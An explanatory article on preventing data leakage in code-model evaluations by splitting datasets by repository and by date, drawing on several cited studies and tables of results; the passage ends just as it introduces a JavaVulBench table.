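# Splitting datasets by source repository and by date to prevent leakage in language-model evaluations

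## Train-test splits and the ways they leak

A train-test split divides a dataset into examples used to train a machine-learning model and examples held back to test it. The test is meant to predict how the model will do on new examples. If the two parts are too closely related, the model can score well by drawing on something it picked up in training and would not have in actual use. Researchers call this leakage. Two common defences are to keep everything from one source on the same side of the split, and to train only on data from before some date and test on data from after it. In medical imaging, a source may be a patient. For language models that write or repair code, it is usually a repository, which stores the files of one software project and a record of every change to them.

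### What the held-back examples are for

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the train-test split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Developers may do whatever they like with the training set. A model that has only memorised the answers will look perfect there, so the score that counts comes from the test set, which was not used in training.

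Most projects also need a third set, for validation. A developer has to decide how long to train, which model to start from and how to word the instructions, which means comparing candidates. If the developer compares them on the test set, the winner's score partly reflects luck with those particular examples, and the effect of luck grows with the number of candidates. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* calls this multi-test leakage and lists it among three common sources of leakage. Making these choices on separate validation data avoids the problem. The validation set needs to be separated from the training set as strictly as the test set is, because otherwise the developer will tend to pick the candidate that benefits most from the leak.

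The usual way to make these sets is to shuffle the examples and deal them out by chance, say 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing (leaving validation aside). There is a good argument for doing so. Suppose that every example is an independent draw from one fixed process, and that the examples the model will meet in use come from that process too. A test example then stands in the same relation to the training set as a future example does. It is one more draw, and the training set carries no special information about it. Write *s*(*f*, *z*) for the score of the trained model *f* on example *z*. For *m* test examples,

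E[(*s*(*f*, *z*₁) + … + *s*(*f*, *z*ₘ)) / *m*] = E[*s*(*f*, *z*)],

where the *z* on the right is a fresh example from the world. The test average is right in expectation, and the only error left is the chance error of a finite sample, which shrinks as the test set grows.

Statisticians call the two conditions "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), and either can fail without the other. Independence fails when one example carries information about another beyond what the general process would give. Identical distribution fails when future data differ from the sample, as happens when programmers abandon one library for another. Shuffling fixes neither problem. It makes the test set resemble the training set as closely as possible, including in whatever the two share by accident. A random split of such data measures how the model would do on items missing at random from the same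 projects and years, which is rarely how anyone intends to use it.

### Two bug fixes, a week apart

In an invented example, a dataset holds several thousand bug fixes from a few hundred open-source projects, and the model must write each fix from the bug report and the faulty code. One project is a program for booking meeting rooms. In February its developers switched the database from local time to UTC, which broke two features. On 3 March a developer fixed the reminder emails, which had started going out an hour early. On 10 March the same developer fixed the calendar export, which showed every meeting an hour too early. A random split puts the calendar fix in training and the reminder fix in the test set.

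A random split makes this likely. If each fix has an 80 percent chance of going to training, a test fix from a project with two fixes will have the other one in training four times out of five. If the project contributed ten fixes, the chance that the other nine all stay out of training is about one in two million.

The most obvious thing the two fixes can share is copied text. The developer wrote five lines that convert UTC to local time for the reminders, then pasted them into the calendar export and changed one variable name. A model trained on the calendar fix has been trained on nearly the exact answer to the test question. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect of exact copies in a much simpler setting, with small classifiers on tables of data. Sharma added copies of a fifth of the test rows, answers included, to the training set. This raised ROC-AUC,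 the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by an average of 1.5 percentage points across eight datasets. Random forests, which can isolate a very small region of the data, gained 2.6 points, and logistic regression, which fits one straight boundary to everything, gained 0.7. These gains are small, but a language model can memorise far more than either classifier, so its gain could be larger. Programmers also copy code between projects, so near-duplicates (copies with only trivial edits) can appear on both sides of a split even when the projects differ.

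Even without the pasted lines, the fixes share the project's habits and names. Its developers call their clock function `bk_clock`, pass the time zone as the second argument and wrap every error in a custom class. A model trained on the calendar fix can follow these conventions immediately, while a model new to the project would have to find them in the code supplied with the bug report, or guess. Searching for copies won't catch the problem, because no whole line needs to match. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a similar problem in a medical study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but had different tissue images of the same patient in its training and test sets.

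Leakage is harder to spot when the labels of two examples share a cause. A label is the correct answer attached to an example, which here is the fix itself, and both fixes exist because of the switch in February. Even if someone rewrote the calendar fix in another style and renamed everything in it, training on it would still teach the model to convert from UTC when this project shows something an hour off, which is also the answer to the reminder bug.

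Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, found leakage while studying how long lines of code survive, using 32.5 million lines from 120 repositories. An early model scored so well that Gurov did not believe the result. The models used only features available when a programmer added the line, so the inputs could not leak information from the future. The leak came from outcomes shared between training and test lines. Lines added in the same commit (a single recorded change) share their context and tend to survive or be deleted together. Of the lines from one commit that developers later deleted, two thirds were removed together in a single later commit.

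The remaining leak is knowledge of later events. The calendar fix was written a week after the reminder fix, yet it is in the training set while the reminder fix is in the test set. The developer wrote in its description that this was the same mistake as in the reminders, and its code calls a helper function that the reminder fix had introduced. On 3 March neither the description nor the helper existed, so nobody repairing the reminders could have used them. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that relies on machine learning, warns of the same fault in time series, where a random split gives the training data information "from the future". If the draw had put the reminder fix in training and the calendar fix in the test set, the model would have had no advance knowledge, but the pasted lines, the names and the February switch would still connect the two.

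### What counts as leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (whatever the model has to predict) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Later work builds on this definition. Sharma points out that it covers leaks through single input features as well as through whole training examples. The calendar fix is a leak through a whole training example.

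Whether information is "legitimate" depends on the purpose it is used for, so Kaufman and colleagues define the modelling goal explicitly before they decide what counts as a leak. They wanted to address a gap in the earlier work on leakage, which was sparse and too narrow to cover cases where the i.i.d. assumption fails, such as the booking project.

For a language model, leakage is information that reaches the model through training or retrieval but would not be available in the use the score is meant to predict. By this definition, the name `bk_clock` is a leak if the model will be used on projects it has never trained on, but not if the booking team plans to train a model on its own history and use it on next month's bugs. The description from 10 March is a leak in both cases, because someone fixing a bug doesn't have notes written the following week. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly count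 dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the claim concerns data with that same dependence.

Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan also supplied the best-known figures on how widespread leakage is. They gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found errors in machine-learning studies. Leakage was among the errors in all 22, and the errors affected 294 papers in total. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the leaks into eight types. Three of these, duplicates across the split, temporal leakage and non-independent samples, cover most of what the two bug fixes have in common. By May 2024 their online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers, from 41 reviews in 30 fields. It includes a 2018 review of software engineering that found temporal leakage in 11 of 58 papers, and a review of research on predicting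 court decisions that found errors in 156 of 171.

Kapoor and Narayanan call their count of 294 a lower bound because different fields have different names for the same mistake, which makes the reviews hard to find, and because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. They searched for reviews that had found errors, so the count does not show what share of all machine-learning papers have a leak.

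A leak does not always overturn a result. It did in civil war prediction, the case that Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined themselves. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, the advantage disappeared. In Sharma's experiments, by contrast, rescaling the inputs using the whole dataset leaked information from the test set but changed the average score by about a hundredth of a point. How much a leak matters depends on how directly it reveals the answer and how well the model can exploit it.

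### Three routes into a language model

Leaked material can reach a language model by three routes, and the evaluator has a firm hold on only two of them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. In the booking example so far, the leak happened this way, because the calendar fix was in the fine-tuning set. Evaluators who do their own fine-tuning control this route completely because they choose the examples.

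Retrieval can leak answers at test time. Many systems search a stored collection, called the retrieval index, for material similar to the question and add it to the model's input. Suppose the evaluator has removed the booking project from the fine-tuning data but built the index from the full dataset. A search on the report about early reminders will very likely return the calendar fix, and the model can copy the conversion from it without having learned it beforehand. The evaluator can control what is retrieved when using their own index, but this is much harder when the system searches the live web.

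Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a developer trains the base model on an enormous amount of text, including public code. If the developer collected the booking project's repository in the summer, the model had trained on both fixes before the evaluator split the data. Leakage through pretraining is called contamination. It also occurs outside code. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes how a model asked to predict a court's decision may instead recall the actual ruling from its training data. Evaluators rarely have a say in pretraining, so they can only choose the base model and the test items, using the training cutoff (the date at which the pretraining data is said to end) as a guide.

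Closing one leakage route leaves the others open. For example, moving the calendar fix out of the fine-tuning set doesn't stop it from leaking through the index or the base model.

### Four ways to divide the data

A random split assigns individual examples to training or test by chance, ignoring source and date, so the reminder fix can end up in training and the calendar fix in test, or the reverse.

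A repository split, which papers also call a cross-project or project-disjoint split, assigns each repository entirely to training or test, so two fixes from the same repository are always in the same set.

A date split, also called a temporal or time-segmented split, puts examples from before a chosen date in the training set and later ones in the test set. If the date is 7 March, the reminder fix goes in the training set and the calendar fix in the test set.

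In a combined split, every test example is later than all the training examples and comes from a repository that is not in the training set. The calendar fix could therefore be a test example only if the training set excluded the reminder fix and everything else from the booking project.

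## Choosing a split that matches how the model will be used

None of the four splits is right for every use. The evaluator first has to decide which future use the score should predict, which in practice means deciding what the model will have had a chance to learn from by then. The training set should contain the same kind of material and nothing else.

### From planned use to split

| Planned use | What the model can learn from | Matching split |
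|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a known project | Examples from the same project, older and newer | Random |
| Working on a new project | Other projects, of any date | Repository |
| Tomorrow's work in a known project | Earlier examples from the same project and others | Date |
| A new project tomorrow | Earlier examples from other projects only | Combined |

Most of this mapping comes from *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which explains it using an imaginary developer called Alice. Alice has written comments for some of the methods (named blocks of code) in her project and wants a model to write the rest. She can train it on her existing comments, and the uncommented methods may be older or newer than those comments, so a random split fits. If she has never written a comment, the model has to learn from other people's projects,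 so a repository split fits. If her editor suggests a comment each time she finishes a method, the model can only have trained on earlier data, so a date split fits. Nie and colleagues also mention the combined split, but they think it is less realistic for users because a team with its own earlier code would normally train on that code.

The random split matches Alice's use less well than the table suggests. She is filling gaps in one project at one moment, whereas a random split over many projects uses code from project A in 2020 to help with project B in 2019, and code from B in 2020 to help with A in 2019. No real tool is in that position. The closest realistic use is a fixed archive in which somebody has labelled a random part and wants a model to label the rest.

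The same reasoning applies outside code. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) lists random, temporal and disjoint splits, the last of which can separate data by source, and recommends choosing among them according to the intended use. Gurov's work on predicting how long lines of code survive shows how much the choice can affect a result. Using the same lines for each split, Gurov's model put 83 percent of pairs of lines in the right order of removal under a split by file, and 72 percent when it trained on the past and predicted the following half-year. A split by repository gave the lowest figure. A team that wants forecasts for its own code would overestimate the model's accuracy if it relied on the file split and underestimate it if it relied on the repository split.

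### One model, three training sets

Researchers had seldom chosen a split to match how the model would be used. Nie and colleagues looked at 18 earlier papers on models that write comments or name methods. Fifteen used a random split, four used a repository split (one used both), and none split by date.

To find out how much this mattered, Nie and colleagues collected methods from 160 popular Java projects on GitHub and paired each with the first sentence of its documentation comment. For the date split, they trained on code that existed on 1 January 2019, validated on code added during 2019, and tested on code added during 2020. For the random and repository splits, they aimed for 70 percent training, 10 percent validation and 20 percent test. They then cut every training set to the same size, 50,879 examples. They also trained their models from scratch, so each model learned only from its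 split's training set.

The shared test sets are the most useful part of the design, because if each split had its own test set, a lower score might only mean that one set contained harder methods. Nie and colleagues kept the examples that both splits in each pair had assigned to testing. For the repository and date splits, these are the methods that developers added in 2020 to projects the repository split had held out. The repository-trained model was not trained on any of those projects, while the date-trained model was trained on them as they stood before 2019. Both models generate comments for the same 2,220 methods, so any difference in score comes from the training data. A single test set shared by all three splits would have been too small.

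The main results are BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences a generated comment shares with the developer's own, with 100 for identical wording. The figures below are for the strongest of three comment-writing models, a small Transformer, the network design used by current language models.

| Training sets compared | Shared test examples | BLEU | BLEU without near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
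| Random / repository | 3,362 | 58.1 / 14.1 | 26.8 / 13.1 |
| Random / date | 2,013 | 65.6 / 56.3 | 21.4 / 14.6 |
| Repository / date | 2,220 | 14.3 / 56.1 | 11.6 / 15.1 |

BLEU falls by more than 40 points when the model can't train on code from the test project, and by about 9 when it can't train on later code. The 9-point figure may overstate the drop for a team that retrains often, because the validation year left a gap of at least twelve months between the training and test code.

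The scores are suspiciously high whenever the model has seen the project. With random training, it reproduced 41.1 percent of the developers' comments word for word, which few people could do by understanding the code. With repository training, it reproduced 1.7 percent. The difference comes from repeated comments. Nie and colleagues had removed exact duplicates (the same code with the same comment), but 56.3 percent of the test comments still appeared verbatim in the training data, attached to different code. The last column shows the scores on the test examples left after their strictest filter, which discarded about two thirds of them as near-duplicates of training examples. The gap between repository and date training shrinks from 41.8 points to 3.5, but the order of the splits stays the same.

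Whether the filtered or unfiltered column is more useful depends on how the model will be used. Java projects contain many methods that differ in one word, and a developer who writes another such method wants the same comment with one word changed. The unfiltered score better predicts how well the model will work for that developer. The filtered score is more useful for someone who wants to know whether a model can describe code unlike anything in its training data.

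### When the better model depends on the split

A wrong split can raise some models' scores more than others', which is more harmful than an equal increase because it can change which model ranks first. Nie and colleagues also tested two models that propose a name for a method after reading its body with the name hidden. They scored the names by F1, which combines the share of proposed words that are right with the share of true words that the model found. If the true name is `sendReminderEmail` and the model proposes `sendEmail`, both proposed words are right but one of the three true words is missing, so F1 is 80 percent.

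Code2Vec scored higher than Code2Seq under the random split (57.9 vs. 46.5) but lower under the repository split (16.7 vs. 33.0), on the same test methods. Nie and colleagues also found that Code2Vec scored higher under the date split (56.2 vs. 42.9).

This is because Code2Vec picks a complete name from those in its training data, while Code2Seq builds one word by word. Suppose several classes in the booking project already have a method called `toCalendarEntry`, and a developer writes another. Code2Vec gets every word right if it recognises the pattern. In a project Code2Vec has never seen, the right name may not be in its training data, and it cannot make a new one. Code2Seq can still put together `to`, `calendar` and `entry` if those words appeared elsewhere in its training data.

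Neither ranking is wrong. A team that wants name suggestions for its own growing project should prefer Code2Vec, while a company selling a tool to outside customers should prefer Code2Seq. It would be a mistake to publish either ranking as the answer to which model is better without saying which use it applies to.

For 72.5 percent of the test methods, the correct name was already in the training data. When Nie and colleagues removed those methods, Code2Seq scored higher than Code2Vec even under the random split, 39.9 to 28.1. Code2Vec's advantage came from reusing names in the training data. This helps in a project whose developers reuse names, but it is weak evidence of how well the model can read unfamiliar code.

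Tao, Wang and colleagues (2021) found a similar reversal for commit messages, the short notes in which developers describe a change. In *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models*, they collected 450,000 commits in each of five programming languages and split them by individual commit (at random), by timestamp and by project. The table gives their BLEU scores, averaged over the five languages. They used a different variant of BLEU from Nie and colleagues, so the score levels are not comparable between the two studies.

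| Model | Random | Date | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen | 17.82 | 9.86 | 5.97 |
| PtrGNCMsg | 16.74 | 12.98 | 8.61 |
| NMT | 14.18 | 8.41 | 6.46 |
| CommitGen | 14.12 | 6.82 | 5.83 |
| CoDiSum | 13.01 | 11.17 | 7.76 |

NNGen finds the most similar change in the training set and reuses its message. It ranks first under the random split, but under the other two splits it falls behind PtrGNCMsg, which generates new messages. CoDiSum moves from last place to second. Unlike Code2Vec, NNGen lost its lead under a date split, so looking up old answers does not guarantee good results on future work in known projects, because the results depend on how often those answers recur.

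This evidence is weaker than that of Nie and colleagues in one respect, because Tao and colleagues used a different test set for each split, so part of every drop may come from harder test items. Results also differ between languages, which the averages don't show. On C# projects, NNGen still outscored PtrGNCMsg under the repository split, 9.89 to 8.08. With only 100 repositories per language, a few large projects could determine such a result.

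Work on commit messages has since moved from these models to prompting large language models. In *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V2-Chat did best. The choice of split still matters when the prompt contains worked examples, because they can leak answers just as retrieved material can.

Newer evidence also suggests that dates affect which language model looks best. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that web text changes strongly over time and that old test samples predict later performance poorly. It also found that taking the samples' dates into account identified the model that would do best in future more often than pooling all dates into one score.

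### Comparisons from 2026

Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent repeat of the three-way comparison in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*. They trained CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters, to detect whether a commit fixes a security flaw. They used 88,687 commits to C and C++ projects and tested all three splits, keeping related repositories such as forks together in the repository split. F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.88 with the random split, 0.76 with the repository split and 0.58 with the date split. When they gave the model only the code changes, without the commit messages, F1 was 0.64, 0.53 and 0.43, respectively.

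This order differs from the one Nie and colleagues found, where the date split reduced performance far less than the repository split did. Loose and colleagues traced the difference to their data, merged from 20 collections. Those collections covered different repositories in different periods, so a larger share of later test commits came from projects absent from the training set. When Loose and colleagues moved a fixed-size window along the timeline and trained a new model at each position, F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.29. The share of real security fixes among the test commits also fell, which lowers F1 on its own.

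The table of uses above can be misleading for date splits. A date split represents future work in a known project only if the test projects also appear in the training set. In merged data they often don't, so the evaluator unintentionally ends up with something closer to a combined split by repository and date.

Loose and colleagues also fine-tuned a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, with 80 billion parameters. On a smaller dataset, its F1 was 0.69 with a random split and 0.67 with a repository split. This small gap could be due to either the model's size or the dataset, since the F1 of UniXcoder, with 125 million parameters, fell by only 0.03 on the same data. F1 also understates the loss. When they allowed at most one false alarm per 200 harmless commits, Qwen3-Coder-Next missed 86 percent of the fixes under the random split and 95 percent under the repository split. They did not test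 this model with a date split.

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) compared the splits on a related task, identifying vulnerable methods in a set of about 30,600 from more than 700 Java projects. The results show how hard it is to predict which split will lower a model's score more. UniXcoder scored 0.446 with the random split, 0.298 with the repository split and 0.171 with the date split. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B scored 0.341, 0.062 and 0.335, so its score fell sharply on new projects but barely changed on later data.

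Some of the drop in scores is an effect of the metric. A model that outputs probabilities needs a cut-off above which a method is labelled vulnerable, and Szolnoki and Antal kept the default of 0.5. CodeBERT scored zero on both the repository and date splits because it labelled every method safe. But on a measure of how well the models rank the methods, which needs no cut-off, CodeBERT did as well as UniXcoder on the repository split (0.347 and 0.346), and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B was not far behind at 0.310. Choosing the cut-off on validation data might have made the drops look much smaller.

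Both studies run the full comparison of random, repository and date splits only on small models. They confirm that the choice of split changes the score by a lot, but they don't settle how large the differences are for the strongest current models or whether their rankings would reverse.

### Do repository splits understate usefulness?

Nie and colleagues think that splitting by repository may understate a model's usefulness. In their experiments, models trained on a repository split scored lower than models trained on a date split, on every metric and in both tasks. They regard helping a developer in her editor as a more realistic use than writing comments for a project with none. If they are right about that, earlier papers that used a repository split made their models look less useful than they would have been to most developers.

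Other experiments support the premise that a project's own history is useful for training. Tao and colleagues took one target project per language and tested the same type of model on it after three kinds of training. The average BLEU score was 3.57 after training on other projects, 14.45 after training on the target project alone and 17.02 after training on both. The test set stayed the same, so the comparison is fair, but the C# project raises the averages, with scores of 5.03, 28.82 and 40.04. For the C++ and Python projects, adding other projects to the target's own history made almost no difference.

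In *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) tested larger models on a task closer to everyday use. They fine-tuned code-completion models on the past code of two organisations, Apache and Spring, and tested them on each developer's most recent changes. The smallest model, with 60 million parameters, improved significantly for 64 percent of 136 developers and got significantly worse for one. Code Llama, with 7 billion, was tested on 20 developers; it improved significantly for 55 percent of them and got significantly worse for none. Fine-tuning helped Code Llama even though it had very likely already trained on code from both organisations. A repository split would not have measured this benefit, because it keeps the test repositories' past code out of training.

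A current agent can pick up a project's habits without fine-tuning. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt 24 past changes to a repository, compare each attempt with what the developers had actually done, and write notes for itself. They then gave it seven later tasks. In the best of four set-ups, the overlap between the files it edited and those the developers had edited rose from 61 to 80 percent. In another set-up it stayed at 71 percent. Seven tasks from one private repository are too few to show how large the benefit usually is, but testing on later tasks from the same repository is the right design when the agent will be used for future work in a project it already knows.

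A repository split is still a good choice for tools that regularly encounter new projects. Loose and colleagues have in mind a monitor that watches the open-source packages a company depends on and flags unannounced security fixes. Such a monitor will keep encountering repositories it wasn't trained on, so a score based on repositories from its training data would greatly overstate its performance.

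Even without a product in mind, researchers may also use a repository split to test whether a model has learned something general about code or only the conventions of certain projects. A date split leaves those conventions in both the training and test sets. Nie and colleagues accept this point and suggest that the combined split, although unlike ordinary use, may be the better way for researchers to measure performance on unseen examples.

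Sometimes the data limit which split is usable. Loose and colleagues used repository splits for the rest of their experiments because the changing mix of projects made their date split impossible to interpret.

Szolnoki and Antal recommend using the repository split for the headline figure by default. That makes sense for a public benchmark whose users will mostly scan other people's code, but less so for a company that tunes a model on its own repositories. The company also can't treat the repository score as a minimum, because UniXcoder did worse on the date split than on the repository split in Szolnoki and Antal's results.

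Developers often don't know in advance who will use a model. In that case, Nie and colleagues recommend running several splits and comparing the results. It takes less work to build one test set that covers two uses and report a separate score for each. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) does this with its SWE-Proof dataset. Five repositories are used only for training, six only for testing, and one large web framework for both. Of the 109 code-generation test tasks, 47 come from that framework and 62 from repositories not used in training. Readers can use the score for the group that matches their own situation.

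## Splitting by source repository

### What examples from one project share

The two bug fixes in the booking project shared a clock function, an error class and a developer. Most code in a project is related in this way, because developers call the same helper functions, start new files from the same template and correct each other's style in review. Teams also have their own labeling habits. One team may record every crash as a security flaw, while another records only the crashes an attacker could trigger.

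A model can exploit these habits without learning the task. Suppose it has to find the security fixes among 200 commits, 100 from each of two projects. The first project has 60 fixes and the second has 5. A model that labels every commit from the first project a fix, and none from the second, finds 60 of the 65 fixes and raises 40 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.73. It has learned only to tell the two projects apart, which doesn't help it find fixes in a third.

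Projects are easy to tell apart. Loose and colleagues plotted the vectors (lists of numbers) that CodeBERT uses to represent commits, and commits from the same repository clustered together, both before and after training on security fixes. The plot does not prove that the model uses the clusters. Their logistic regression gives better evidence, because it was trained on word frequencies in the code changes and could not follow what the code does. Its F1 was 0.62 with a random split and 0.47 with a repository split. This drop suggests that a project's vocabulary alone is enough to inflate a score, though some of the drop may be ordinary trouble with unfamiliar words.

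### What counts as one group

Before dividing anything, the evaluator has to decide which examples belong together.

| Unit | What stays on one side | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| File | Lines or methods from one file | Names, helpers and copied code in neighbouring files |
| Commit | Everything that one recorded change added | Other changes to the same feature |
| Directory | One part of a project | Project-wide conventions, and commits that touch several parts |
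| Repository | One project | Forks and copies, and other projects by the same team |
| Owner | All projects of one person or organisation | Code copied from elsewhere |

A sensible rule is to split by the smallest unit that contains everything that will be new to the model in use. For a tool meant for unfamiliar projects, that unit is at least the repository. If the tool will be used in new organisations, the unit is the repository's owner, since an organisation like Apache maintains many repositories with overlapping developers and conventions. Larger units leave fewer groups to split, which makes the result less precise.

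Splitting a code dataset by file can leak information into the test set. In the paper that introduced Code2Seq, Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018) explained that method names recur across a project's files and that the files often contain duplicates. They split their own data by project, whereas an older dataset, made for Code2Vec, was split by file. Code2Vec's F1 was 58.4 on the older dataset and 42.7 on theirs, while Code2Seq's was 66.6 and 59.2. The datasets contain different projects, so these differences can't be attributed entirely to the split. LeClair and McMillan (2019) recommended splitting by project for datasets that pair code with comments.

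Some kinds of data need to be split by a unit other than the repository. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the detection of malicious software packages, splits by whole package so that fragments of one package never appear on both sides of the split. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a split within a single repository that keeps each class (a bundle of data and methods) on the same side as its ancestors and descendants. A class inherits methods from its ancestors, so training on one would expose part of the other.

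The phrase "stratified by repository" causes confusion because it is used with two opposite meanings. *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)* (2026) presents a system that traces a bug report to the faulty line. It uses the phrase to mean that bug reports are split so that each set gets a representative mix of projects, so its scores apply to new bugs in known projects. In *split_dataset.rs*, a small program from the code editor Zed, the phrase means that no repository appears in two sets, so scores from that kind of split apply to new projects.

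### The same model under different units

Gurov measured how much the splitting unit matters by changing only the split and keeping the model and the lines of code fixed. Developers had added the lines to 120 TypeScript repositories within the same half-year. The model ranked the lines by how soon they would be removed, either with their whole file or in an edit that deleted more than 20 of the file's lines.

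Gurov scored the ranking by concordance. If one line lasted two months and another lasted three years, the model orders the pair correctly by giving the first line the higher risk. Concordance is the share of such pairs in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A line that still exists when the data end counts as outliving any line removed at a younger age.

| How Gurov separated training and test lines | Concordance for removal |
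|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By removal event (lines deleted together stay together) | 0.77 |
| By the commit that added them | about 0.75 |
| By directory | about 0.75 |
| Forward in time | 0.72 |

The file split adds about 0.11 to the forward result, and most of that comes from shared commits. Suppose one commit adds a payment feature in ten files, and a year later the team drops the feature and deletes all ten. A split by file puts about half of them in training. The model's inputs include facts about the commit and its author, which are the same for every line the commit added. The model can use these facts to match the remaining files to those in training and predict that they will be deleted too.

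In an earlier draft, Gurov attributed the leak to lines being deleted together rather than added together, but the results in the table contradict this. Keeping lines that were deleted together on the same side of the split lowers concordance only to 0.77. Splitting by commit lowers it further, to within about 0.03 of the forward result, even though lines from one mass deletion can still fall on both sides. The leak was also smaller, about 0.06, when Gurov predicted small local edits, probably because such edits seldom remove everything a commit added.

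Gurov repeated the forward test from five starting dates, and 0.72 was the highest concordance for removal. The lowest was 0.55, and the result depended on which projects happened to be clearing out code.

Gurov's repository split gave the lowest score of all, but it measures how well the model transfers to projects it has never seen. Gurov estimated that the underlying rate at which projects discard code was 12.5 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. A model can learn a project's rate from its history, but a repository split keeps the test projects' history out of training.

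### Assigning the groups

Once the evaluator has chosen the unit to split by, each example needs the identifier of its group. The evaluator can then shuffle the groups with a fixed seed, a number that makes the shuffle repeatable, and assign each whole group to training, validation or test. The validation set needs repositories that appear in neither of the other two sets.

This takes very little code, but *split_dataset.rs* shows how the details can go wrong. The program groups examples by the web address of their repository, shuffles the addresses and deals them out, and it comes with an automatic test that the resulting sets share no repository. It has three weaknesses:

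- Examples without an address are dealt out one by one, so two of them from the same project can end up on opposite sides. It would be safer to drop them or to put them all in training.
- The program does not sort the addresses before shuffling. It reads them from a hash map, which in Rust returns its contents in a different order on each run, so the same seed can produce a different split. Sorting first solves this.
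- It compares addresses as plain text, so two spellings of one address count as two repositories.

An evaluator can assign repositories to splits by hashing instead of shuffling. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The evaluator might hash each repository's identifier to a number from 0 to 99 and put the repository in the training split if the number is below 80. New examples from a repository then go into the same split as its earlier ones, and adding repositories never moves the old ones. A permanent identifier works better than a name, because a renamed repository would get a new number and might switch splits.

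*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* applies the same idea to individual programs in the DafnyBench collection. It assigns each program to a side of the split using only a hash of the program's content. Each program can yield two tasks, writing the code and repairing its annotations, and both always land on the same side. This protects only against reuse of the identical program, because changing one character can change the hash completely.

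Shuffling or hashing does not balance the sets, so Loose and colleagues used a greedy algorithm, which assigns groups one at a time and makes the choice that looks best at each step, followed by local search, which tries small changes and keeps the improvements. They separated the test set first, then divided the rest into training and validation sets. They set aside 20 percent each for testing and validation because grouping by repository reduces the effective sample size.

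The training and test sets also need similar proportions of each label. In the data of Loose and colleagues, the share of security fixes varies considerably between projects, so a few unusual repositories can give the test set a much higher or lower share than the training set. F1 would then change even if the model were equally good at recognising fixes. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* preserves the proportions of malicious and harmless packages in its split where possible. Perfect balance is often impossible when repositories are kept whole, and it is better to report the remaining difference than to break up a repository to remove it.

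When a dataset has few repositories, the result of a single split can depend heavily on which ones are in the test set. The smallest dataset of Alon and colleagues had 11 Java projects, and the test set was just one of them. Grouped cross-validation makes better use of such data. The evaluator divides the repositories into, say, five parts and trains five models, testing each on the part left out of its training. Every example then gets one prediction from a model that was not trained on its repository. With 11 projects, the evaluator can feasibly leave out one at a time, which gives 11 separate scores and shows whether the model fails on some kinds of project.

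Full cross-validation requires one training run per part, which takes little compute for logistic regression but a lot for a large language model. If the compute required is too much, the evaluator can instead repeat the split with a few different seeds and report the average and the spread.

### When one repository holds a third of the test set

Repositories vary greatly in size. The main dataset of Loose and colleagues covers 1,341 projects, but 35 of them supply three quarters of the commits.

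When one repository is much larger than the rest, it is risky to split by number of repositories instead of number of examples, as *split_dataset.rs* does. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples from 100 repositories, with 3,000 from the largest and about 71 from each of the others. An 80/20 split by number of repositories puts the largest in the training set four times out of five, leaving about 1,400 test examples. Otherwise, the test set has about 4,300 examples, 69 percent of them from that one repository.

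A dominant repository distorts the score even if the set has the right size. If it holds a share *w* of the test examples, the average score is

*s* = *w* · *s*₁ + (1 − *w*) · *s*₂,

where *s*₁ is the model's average on that repository and *s*₂ its average on all the others. With *w* at one third, a change that raises *s*₁ by 15 points and does nothing elsewhere raises the total by 5 points. Anyone who sees only the total will take this for a general improvement.

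The distortion can be larger for measures that compare pairs. At one of Gurov's five starting dates, a single repository accounted for 37.5 percent of the deletions in the test data. Concordance for deletions of any kind was 0.68 to 0.69 with that repository and 0.59 to 0.61 without it. A model can raise its overall concordance by identifying which project is deleting code, even if it can't predict which of that project's lines will be deleted. Gurov therefore recommends comparing lines only within their own project and reporting the largest project's share of the test set. Within-project scoring does not remove leakage, though. For removals, the file split still gave 0.71 within projects, against 0.61 forward in time.

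When one repository is much larger than the rest, evaluators can average the scores by repository, so that each counts equally, or cap the number of examples taken from any one repository. They can also keep the large repository in training if the remaining ones are varied enough to test on. In SWE-Proof, one large web framework supplies 231 of the 500 code-generation tasks. It would have dominated either side alone, so the split divides its tasks between training and test, 184 to 47.

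### Testing the claim made for JavaVulBench

Szolnoki and Antal cite work by Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) on vulnerability detection in C and C++ as showing that random splits can inflate F1 by 15 to 40 points compared with repository splits, because near-duplicate methods from one project end up on both sides. They say JavaVulBench reproduces this gap for Java. The table gives their F1 scores, with the drop in points on a scale of 100.

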